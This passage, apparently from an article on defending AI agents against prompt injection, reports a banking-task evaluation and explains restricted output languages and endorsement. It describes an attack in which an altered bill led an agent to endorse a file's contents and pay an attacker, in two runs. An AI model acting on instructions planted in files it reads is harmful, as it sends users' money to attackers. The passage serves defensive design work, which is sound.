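They built an agent in this language and tested it with three models on the same banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both with GPT-5.2. When there was no attack, the agent with that model completed 75% of tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Both successful attacks were versions of the altered bill. The user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the agent endorsed the file's contents and sent the money to the attacker. Without endorsement, the system blocked this attack, but it would also have blocked payment of the genuine bill.

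### Tasks that fit a restricted language

Endorsement is safer when the value can only be one of a few options. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts an email into one of n categories and uses the category in its reply. The email's author can influence the choice, but can pass on at most

log₂ n bits

A choice among eight categories carries at most three bits. In the rail example, the quarantined model could answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear" when asked if the train runs, which is about 1.6 bits. The page could make the assistant give the wrong answer, but it couldn't pass an instruction on to another model. Even one bit can do harm, though, if "yes" triggers a purchase.

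Restricted languages therefore suit tasks whose possible answers a designer can list or describe in advance:

| Task | Suitable content |
|---|---|
| Check whether a train runs | One of a few fixed answers |
| Book a ticket | Known stations, a date and a limited number of passengers, with confirmation from the customer |
| Pay a regular supplier | A payee from a list that the customer has approved |
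| Report the status of an order | A fixed message type with an order number |
| Summarise a notice or translate a letter | Free text |
| Handle a complaint | Free text, with a category from a fixed list |
| Follow instructions in a document | Free text, with the customer's approval for each sensitive action |

When a task needs free text, a grammar can still define the fields around it. The rail assistant could show the customer a summary of the station's notice as ordinary text, while its booking tool accepts only a station, a date and a number. If another agent needs the summary, it should receive it in a data field, still labeled as untrusted.
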